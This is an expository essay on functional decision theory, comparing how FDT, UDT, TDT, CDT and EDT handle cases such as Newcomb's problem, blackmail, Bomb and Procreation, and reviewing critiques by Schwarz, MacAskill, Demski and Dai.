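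If the blackmailer is fallible, FDT does not always tell the victim to refuse. Let e be the chance that she wrongly expects payment from someone who would refuse:

Loss if she would pay = 1,000

Loss if she would refuse = e × 1,000,000

An agent who follows FDT refuses if e is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of 0.09%, where refusing costs $900 on average. If the letter arrives anyway, she still refuses, although she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will now cost her the full million. At 0.11% she would pay. (The paper prints this figure as 0.011%, which is a slip.)

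### The button and the lesion

FDT's advice can also depend on how someone draws the graph. Soares and Levinstein applied FDT to Egan's case of a man deciding whether to press a button that kills all psychopaths. They assumed that being a psychopath is a matter of how one would act in various circumstances. The output of the man's decision function then helps determine whether he is a psychopath. When he supposes that he presses the button, he also supposes that he is a psychopath and will die, so he doesn't press it.

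They treated *Murder Lesion*, a case of Joyce's, differently. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people bolder but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss, which is worth −30. Of those without it, 10% shoot and always hit, which is worth 10. Not shooting is worth 0. Two thirds of those who shoot therefore have the lesion, so by EDT shooting is worth ⅔ × (−30) + ⅓ × 10, or about −17.

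Soares and Levinstein argued that a lesion cannot change the output of a fixed mathematical function, only how often that function controls what the agent does. In their version of the case, the agent should therefore keep the chance of a lesion at 20% when she considers shooting. Shooting is then worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so she shoots whenever her function is in control.

They acknowledged that one could draw the button case the same way, with psychopathy as a condition that partly controls what a person does. With the figures used earlier for Egan's case, pressing would then be worth 0.49, so the man should press. To choose between the graphs, one must first decide what psychopathy is. That is a reasonable requirement, but neither paper offers a method for meeting it.

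### The cases compared

The entries for EDT assume no tickle defence, and those for UDT1.1 assume that the agent's mathematical intuition is correct. In the last six rows, the entries for TDT and UDT1.1 come from applying those theories' rules.

| Case | EDT | CDT | TDT | UDT1.1 | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both | One box | One box | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Refrains | Smokes | Smokes | Smokes | Smokes |
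| Newcomb's Soda | Chocolate | Vanilla | Vanilla | Vanilla | Vanilla |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Transparent boxes | Both | Both | One box | One box | One box |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | Pays, if the toss is in x |
| Dai's numbered copies | May fail | May fail | May fail | Succeeds | Succeeds if she chooses a policy |
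| Egan's button | Does not press | No stable answer | Depends on the graph | Depends on the intuition | Depends on the graph |
| Death in Damascus | Stays | No stable answer | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Ahmed's random coin | Buys | Declines | Buys | Buys | Buys |
| Death on Olympus | Climbs | Does not climb | Climbs | Climbs | Climbs |
| Cosmic ray | $1, if she expects to take it | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
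| XOR blackmail | Pays | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Mechanical blackmail | Pays | Pays | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

FDT does not do better than UDT1.1 in any row. The new cases strengthen the argument against EDT and CDT, but they provide no reason to prefer FDT to UDT1.1.

### Supposing that a function had a different output

An agent in Damascus has to consider both "if I stay, Death will find me here" and "if I flee, Death will find me there". Her decision function has only one output for a given input, so at least one of these conditionals has a logically impossible premise. MIRI compares this to asking how the world would look if the largest number in the set {1, 2, 3} were something other than 3. FDT therefore needs counterpossibles (conditionals with impossible premises), as TDT and UDT did.

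Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant, FDT′, that seems to avoid reasoning about impossibilities. The agent asks what would happen if she used some other function, f, rather than what would happen if her own function, d, had a different output. She then acts as the best f would. A person could have used a different function, so her question assumes nothing impossible.

In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor studied d. If the agent imagines only that she now uses f, the prediction does not change and taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. To make the prediction match her act, she has to imagine that everyone who predicted d did so as if d behaved like f, which again supposes that d had an output it does not have. She could instead imagine that she had used f all her life, so that the predictor studied f. But this would not change the choice of a twin who had come to use d independently.

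Yudkowsky and Soares said FDT's main drawback relative to CDT was the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, but they thought the difficulty was technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. People also manage to think about how others' predictions of them would change if they acted differently.

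The comparison with mathematicians is imperfect. A mathematician does not know which of her suppositions is impossible, but an agent who follows FDT may be almost certain that she will take one box and must still work out what would happen if she took both. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to asking how certain curves would behave if Fermat's last theorem, which mathematicians have proved, were false. We may have a rough idea of the answer, but nobody has a general theory for working it out.

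They also argued that CDT has the same problem, because in a deterministic world a follower of CDT compares several acts even though she can perform only one. This answers the objection that it is always a mistake to reason about what cannot happen. But the acts she rejects are impossible only given the past and the laws of physics. A world with a slightly different past is consistent, and philosophers have detailed theories of such worlds, while a world in which a fixed function has a different output contradicts itself.

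Soares and Levinstein had already admitted in March that no full theory of such suppositions existed, and that FDT needed one to succeed. FDT also needed an account of when two different algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together, since a predictor usually has only an approximate model of the agent. They left both to future work, saying that the dependencies were clear in the cases they discussed.

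## Do the cases that led to the theory justify it?

In most of the cases that led to FDT, people who choose as it recommends can expect to end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that these choices are rational. Many critics accept that FDT's followers do well by some measures, but deny that this makes their choices rational.

In 2018 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published *On Functional Decision Theory*, after refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He had recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. Schwarz also thought the theory was wrong. His example was a blackmailer who threatens to ruin someone unless she pays $1. The blackmailer predicts people very well but not perfectly, and the victim knows she will never face this situation again. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely threatened. Schwarz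 answered that she has already been threatened, so she can no longer avoid blackmail.

He admitted that this was not much of an objection. He found it insane to refuse, Yudkowsky and Soares would find it irrational to pay, and neither side could prove its judgement from premises the other accepts. The two sides also disagree about how to count winnings, so comparing winnings is not a neutral test.

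### Two ways to count winnings

Take the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and suppose that the predictor is 99% accurate. The average winnings are:

| | Would leave the thousand | Would take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Those who find the million | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Those who find no million | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Everyone who plays | $990,010 | $11,000 |

Two-boxers do at least as well in each of the first two rows. They do much worse in the third because they rarely find the million. Schwarz thought the better test was how well a theory does across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them. That test favours CDT. Defenders of FDT also count the theory's influence on which problems the agent faces. Schwarz conceded that he couldn't prove his test was right.

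A commenter objected that the situations in which CDT does better are impossible, since a perfect predictor would never put the million in front of a two-boxer. Schwarz replied that his predictors were fallible, so these situations could happen.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never settled on one standard. He said they sometimes compare what agents gain over a lifetime, sometimes what they would average if they faced one problem repeatedly, and sometimes what they would get in situations other than their own. Abram Demski replied in the comments that UDT, at least, has a clear standard, in that its policies have the highest expected utility according to the agent's prior probabilities.

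This makes the claim precise, but the standard still isn't neutral, since a follower of CDT does best by causal expected utility and a follower of EDT by evidential expected utility. Demski thought the theories still differed, because followers of CDT and EDT would often choose to use FDT in future problems, while followers of FDT would keep their own theory. But as the case of the self-modifying AI showed, CDT supports such a change only for predictions not yet made.

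Yudkowsky and Soares limited their claim to "fair" problems, much as Yudkowsky had earlier limited his own claim to decision-determined problems. Schwarz answered that causal theorists do not regard Newcomb's problem as fair, because the agent's winnings depend on what is in the closed box, which she cannot control.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) made a similar point in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* with a second predictor, who gives a million dollars to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and nothing to people who would take one. Two-boxers get rich in this case, so one could use their winnings to argue for two-boxing.

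FDT can handle this case if the agent knows that she will meet both predictors. Suppose both are 99% accurate. Her total expected winnings are:

One-boxing = 990,000 + 10,000 = 1,000,000

Two-boxing = 11,000 + 990,000 = 1,001,000

She therefore takes both boxes under FDT and does better as a result. If she never faces Newcomb's problem, the second predictor rewards a choice she never makes, and no theory of choice could have helped her. The example shows why the claim that FDT's followers end up richer must be restricted to certain problems, but it does not show that FDT gives bad advice.

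Schwarz's *Procreation* is a harder case for FDT. A woman knows that having children would make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she might never have been born, so under FDT she should have them.

Suppose a life without children is worth 100 to her, a life with them 70, and not existing 0. Suppose also that she would have had only a 50% chance of existing if FDT had recommended against children. Under FDT, having children is then worth 70 and not having them is worth 50. But a woman with the same father who follows CDT has no children and gets 100.

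If whole families shared a decision theory, FDT's followers would do better, averaging 70 to CDT followers' 50. In Schwarz's case, though, the father follows FDT whatever theory his daughter follows, so she gains nothing by following it herself. Someone who thinks that being the right kind of agent brings better results has no reason to accept FDT's advice here. To accept it, one must also take the step Yudkowsky took in 2003 and choose as if one controlled the same calculation wherever it takes place.

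### Good dispositions without a new theory

Schwarz agreed that the cases raise an important issue, because people often face something like blackmail or a prisoner's dilemma. He thought that someone designing a successful agent could keep CDT and change what the agent cares about.

In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each twin serves one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish follower of CDT confesses. If she cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own, she looks at the total instead:

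| Total years served | Her twin stays silent | Her twin confesses |
|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 2 | 10 |
| She confesses | 10 | 10 |

Staying silent is now better if her twin is silent and no worse if her twin confesses, so CDT recommends silence. Similarly, a man who would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer will refuse to pay under CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone.

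This may well be how people came to keep promises and resist threats. But changing what someone cares about affects all her choices, including those that nobody predicts. In the mechanical blackmail case, refusing costs the victim $1,000,000 and paying costs $1,000. A follower of CDT will refuse only if defiance is worth at least $999,000 to her. She will then also refuse a blackmailer who picks victims at random, even though refusing doesn't make her less likely to be blackmailed. A follower of FDT would pay that blackmailer and refuse the one who predicts her.

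Caring about other people wouldn't make a follower of CDT take one box in Newcomb's problem either. Schwarz accepted this because he thought such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. His proposal explains how people can get most of FDT's practical benefits without FDT, but it doesn't settle what a selfish person should do when she faces a good predictor.

MacAskill preferred to keep CDT and apply it to more than acts. He distinguished a *criterion of rightness*, which determines which acts are right, from a *decision procedure*, which a person follows when choosing. In chess, whoever delivers checkmate wins, but players do better by following rules of thumb about openings than by thinking only about checkmate. He called his view *global* CDT. It implies that defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right kind of person to be is one who cooperates.

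This is close to Parfit's answer to Gauthier. Demski objected to it because he thought the best decision procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should consist of the best acts. MacAskill can ask why these must agree. As he pointed out, the best procedure depends on the world a person lives in, and a parent would not want her child to follow FDT in a world where people burned its followers at the stake.

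### Reading FDT as advice about commitment

Another way to avoid the dispute is to treat FDT as a theory of commitment. Everyone agrees that a person who expects to face a predicting blackmailer would do well to commit to refusing. Since she can't foresee every such situation, she could make one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Supporters of this reading, which gained attention in 2026, would leave the question of which acts are rational to decision theory. FDT researchers would work out what the general commitment requires, even when it requires an irrational act.

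The proposal keeps most of FDT's practical advice. A stranded hitchhiker who had made the commitment would pay his driver, though he might wish he could keep the money. A causal theorist could accept this without calling it rational to pay for a ride that is already over.

She could not accept all of FDT's advice, however, because a commitment made today cannot cause a prediction made yesterday. Supporters can answer that hardly anyone has made a prediction about us detailed enough to matter. This is true of most people's lives, but not of the standard version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor has often made its prediction before the agent hears about the boxes.

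It is also uncertain whether anyone can make a commitment that she will keep when breaking it would save her life. If she cannot, a good predictor will know this and she will get none of the benefits of committing. On this reading, the cases support becoming someone who keeps such commitments, but they do not establish Yudkowsky and Soares's further claim that CDT is mistaken about acts.

### The bomb

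MacAskill thought any decision theory should satisfy a principle he called *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which an agent who is certain what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. He argued that FDT violates this principle in a case called *Bomb*.

The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs her $100. Left is free, but she can see a live bomb inside that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Long ago, a predictor simulated her choice, then put the bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, or left the box empty if the simulation took Left. According to a note, the predictor predicted Right. The predictor makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

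CDT and EDT recommend Right, since paying $100 is better than dying. Under FDT, she supposes that her decision function outputs Left. The simulation would then have taken Left too, so Left would almost certainly be empty and she would save $100.

To see how extreme this advice is, let L be the amount of money that burning to death would be as bad as losing. Before the prediction, the two policies have these expected costs:

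Take Right on seeing the bomb = 100

Take Left on seeing the bomb = L ÷ 1,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000

Unless L is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars, taking Left is the better policy, so FDT recommends taking Left even when the bomb is in it.

Demski accepted this result. He compared the agent to a gambler who takes a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour and loses. Her loss doesn't show that the bet was a mistake. He also held that a decision problem should specify how agents get into the situation, and that one should judge a theory by how its followers fare in the whole process, in which people who would take Left almost never see a bomb.

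The comparison with gambling overlooks that the agent in front of the bomb can still take the other box, whereas a gambler who has lost cannot change the roll. Demski's reply shows that, before seeing the bomb, it is good to be someone who would take Left. MacAskill could agree and still ask why an agent who has seen the bomb should take Left and burn.

MacAskill also objected to judging acts by prior probabilities. Suppose a woman used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and learned that she prefers hummus. Her prior favours avocado, yet she should obviously choose hummus. Demski gave a good answer, which is that the woman's policy can be to eat whichever she turns out to like. By her prior probabilities, that policy is better than always eating avocado.

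Wei Dai noticed that MacAskill had not specified what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, it will take Left. A real agent who sees a bomb there can then infer that the predictor made a mistake, and her response to the bomb had no influence on the prediction. In that case, UDT recommends Right, as CDT does.

If the simulation also sees a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Dai thought that a selfish person might still choose Right. If she is the simulation, she will stop existing whatever she chooses. If she is real, taking Left will kill her. An agent who follows UDT can't reason this way, because her utilities rank whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". She cares about every copy of herself, and she takes Left so that the real person will save $100.

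Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but said he did not know how to answer someone who had made no such commitment and now wanted to live. He thought this problem might not matter for an AI, which people could build without selfish values, but he thought it made a version of MacAskill's argument work for human beings.

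Bentham's Bulldog rejected the suggestion that the agent might be the simulation, because one can stipulate that simulations are not conscious, and the agent knows that she is conscious. However, Demski's defence depends only on her choosing by the probabilities she had before she saw the bomb, so it does not require her to be unsure who she is.

### Do people's intuitions agree?

Bomb tests FDT less directly than it seems to. The agent who burns is one of the few for whom the prediction was wrong, and she has gained nothing from her willingness to take Left. Her situation is closer to counterfactual mugging than to the hitchhiker case, where the agent pays after being rescued.

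A case from Bentham's Bulldog does have the same structure as the hitchhiker case. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9% accurate simulates a man and wakes him only if she predicts that, thirty years later, he will painfully cut off his own leg for no further benefit. Waking up is very good for him, so people who would cut off a leg do much better on average than people who would not. Under FDT, he should cut off his leg once the thirty years have passed, provided that waking was worth more to him than the leg.

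The blogger thought this was crazy, and many people who would pay the driver would probably agree. They may doubt that anyone could predict an act thirty years ahead, even though the story stipulates that the predictor can. They may also feel a moral obligation to the driver, whereas nobody in the other case gains from the injury. If they would pay out of gratitude and honesty, their judgement about the hitchhiker supports FDT less than it appears to.

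Philosophers disagree even about which answer is intuitive when both boxes are transparent. Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, calls taking both boxes intuitive. Bentham's Bulldog, who also rejects FDT, grants that leaving the thousand appeals to many people. Since the transparent boxes and the hitchhiker have equivalent payoffs, anyone who would pay the driver but take both boxes must either explain why the cases differ or give up one answer.

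Yudkowsky and Soares think such people should stop taking both boxes, but the leg case gives them a reason to keep taking both. Intuitions about particular cases therefore do not favour FDT overall. They support it when the agent pays a modest sum to someone who has helped her, and count against it when she has to injure herself for a benefit that she already has or never received.

### When does a prediction depend on the agent?

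MacAskill doubted that FDT usually gives definite advice, which the objections so far take for granted. A predictor can do better than chance without simulating anyone. For example, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, she could base her predictions only on where people come from. She would not be running the agent's decision function, so FDT would seem to recommend two-boxing. MacAskill thought most predictors would be more like this one than like a simulator. If so, FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem it was meant to solve.

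Demski was willing to accept two-boxing when the predictor uses such weak methods, which seems reasonable. A Scot who knows the predictor's rule already knows the prediction, so her choice gives her no more evidence about the box, and even EDT would tell her to take both. Demski added that one person's choice might still make a small difference. Suppose a tenth of Scots two-box because of a fairy tale they read as children, and the agent is one of them. If she imagines one-boxing despite the story, perhaps she should imagine the others doing so too, though this might not be enough to change the prediction.

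MacAskill replied that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor used a simulation. Nozick never specified how the predictor's theory of choice works. So FDT gives no answer to Newcomb's problem until someone specifies how the predictor works, which one-boxers hadn't thought they needed to know.

Two papers from 2026 show how much depends on this detail. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* draws a causal graph in which the predictor may use facts such as age, sex and education, which can influence a person's decision theory but are not influenced by it. The graph also has an arrow from her decision theory to the prediction, since the predictor might observe things that her theory affects, such as eye movements or brain activity. Without that arrow, changing her theory would not change the prediction.

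*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) suggests that FDT may recommend two-boxing when the predictor sorts people into categories. The paper invites readers to consider four problems in order:

1. A lesion causes cancer and a desire to smoke.
2. A lesion causes cancer and affects which decision rule a person uses.
3. A predictor makes the same prediction for everyone who faces Newcomb's problem.
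4. A predictor makes a separate prediction for each person.

The sequence is meant to give readers who would smoke in the first problem no reason to stop agreeing with CDT before the fourth. FDT agrees with CDT in the first two, because whether someone has the lesion does not depend on the output of a decision function. In the third, FDT would recommend taking one box only if the common prediction depended on what people who reason like the agent would choose. In the fourth, its advice depends on how the predictor works. A defender of FDT can therefore say where it starts to disagree with CDT only if she can tell which predictions depend on the agent's reasoning.

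MacAskill thought drawing this line would produce arbitrary jumps in FDT's recommendations. Suppose a physical process causes both a tendency to one-box and the presence of the million. FDT recommends taking both boxes despite the correlation. Now suppose the process works through a second agent, who observes it, predicts the choice and fills the box accordingly. As this agent becomes more sophisticated, FDT at some point switches to recommending one-boxing, even though the physical difference might be tiny.

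Demski answered that every theory based on expected utility has jumps of this kind. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a very small change can reverse the advice. One can make this more precise by supposing that dependence comes in degrees. Let d be the amount by which an output of "one box" raises the probability that the box is full. The advantage of one-boxing is then

d × 1,000,000 − 1,000

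FDT's advice changes when d passes 0.001, but at that point both acts are equally good, so a small error in d does little harm. This answers the objection that FDT's advice jumps arbitrarily, as long as there is some way to work out d.

MacAskill doubted that there is a fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might print a minus sign wherever ours prints none, and none where ours prints one. If its users put the sign on positive numbers, it computes the same answers as ours in a different notation, but if they read the sign as we do, it computes the negative of each answer. On many accounts of computation, a physical process runs a great many algorithms at once. If so, part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's decision function, and she would have to suppose that the economy changed along with her choice.

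The calculator example in this objection is easier to answer than the economy example. Whatever the sign means, anyone who knows one display can work out the other, and an agent could use that connection without deciding whether the algorithms are "really" the same. As for the economy, an agent could in practice ignore any match she can't find or use, and nobody has found one between a person's brain and the economy. But this rule about what to pay attention to doesn't explain what makes one match real and another accidental. Demski agreed that a successful account should exclude such matches. He thought that other questions, such as which physical systems can suffer, also require an account of which computations are taking place.

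*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) holds that one-boxing must be the answer if we assume that the prediction and the choice both depend on the agent's decision procedure. That follows if FDT is correct, but the critics question both FDT and the assumption.

Schwarz found it unclear even what an agent should suppose when she weighs her options. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes write as if she should imagine performing an act. That can't be right for blackmail, because the advantage of being disposed to refuse is that she receives no threat, and then she never refuses anything. She must instead suppose that FDT outputs "refuse" for that problem. But then everyone who has ever followed FDT would also refuse, and it is unclear what else would change. It is also unclear whether FDT's answers to other problems would stay the same if its answer to one were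 different. If they would not, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of what she would gain from a different act in another.

He also thought the comparison with mathematicians worked against FDT. Mathematicians accept whatever follows from a false supposition, including contradictions, so by their standard an agent could conclude anything from supposing that FDT had a different output.

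Schwarz asked why the agent could not instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box, since such people are possible. Kocurek, who follows CDT, developed a similar idea. "The agent's algorithm" can mean the particular function she uses, whose output could not have been different, or it can mean whichever function she uses, in which case she could have used a different one. He thought the second meaning suited most people better, because they do not know exactly how they make decisions. Using that meaning still leads to FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus, without supposing anything impossible.

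This removes much of the logical difficulty for human agents, but an AI that can read its own code may be certain which function it uses, and would then still have to reason about impossible outputs. The approach also has the difficulty with independent twins that Yudkowsky and Soares found in FDT′. Kocurek thought the impossible suppositions were manageable too, because philosophers have several theories of them, but he left open which theory was best and how an agent should assign the probabilities.

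Bentham's Bulldog considered replacing these suppositions with ordinary conditional probabilities, limited to the outputs of other algorithms. He then imagined an algorithm that checks people for a lesion and, if it finds one, harms their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Smoking would be evidence about that algorithm's output, so under the revised theory, people should not smoke. To avoid this result, FDT needs a measure based on more than correlation for how one algorithm's output depends on another's, and it does not yet have one.

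### Dai's later doubts

By early 2024, Dai was unsure whether UDT was even on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he suggested that MIRI might have interested more philosophers by presenting this line of work as a source of new problems instead of a clear advance. On reflection, he thought this criticism was unfair, since he had not objected when MIRI sent him drafts. UDT had looked like an advance early on because it seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody knew how long the remaining ones would stay open.

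Some of Dai's reasons concern what UDT assumes about an agent. It doesn't allow for a person who cares about herself more than about her exact copies, as most people seem to. It also assumes that an agent can read its own program and work out mathematically which other choices match its own. People can't do this, and Dai did not know how they should reason about such connections. UDT also left unsolved the puzzle that had led him to it, which was how likely one is to be one copy or another. It turns this into a question about how much the agent cares about each possible situation, but doesn't explain where those preferences come from.

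Other reasons concern groups of agents. Dai still saw no clear way to stop agents who choose policies in advance from racing to commit first. He also returned to the prisoner's dilemma in which CDT agents exploit a cooperating majority of TDT or UDT agents, and so have no reason to adopt UDT.

One commenter, who was developing a theory of how agents learn, thought later research had supported the intuition behind UDT, though not its original formal versions. The commenter argued that no theory can do best against every opponent. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A rock would always win against sensible drivers because they would swerve to avoid it, but nobody concludes that the rock is better at making decisions.

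Dai replied that a rock has no decision theory, while a follower of CDT does and can ask whether to change it. The commenter then argued that a follower of CDT could switch to some version of the new theory without ending up worse off, if she chose suitable starting probabilities. Dai found this plausible if the mathematics worked out, but he would not be satisfied if the choice of probabilities turned out to be arbitrary.
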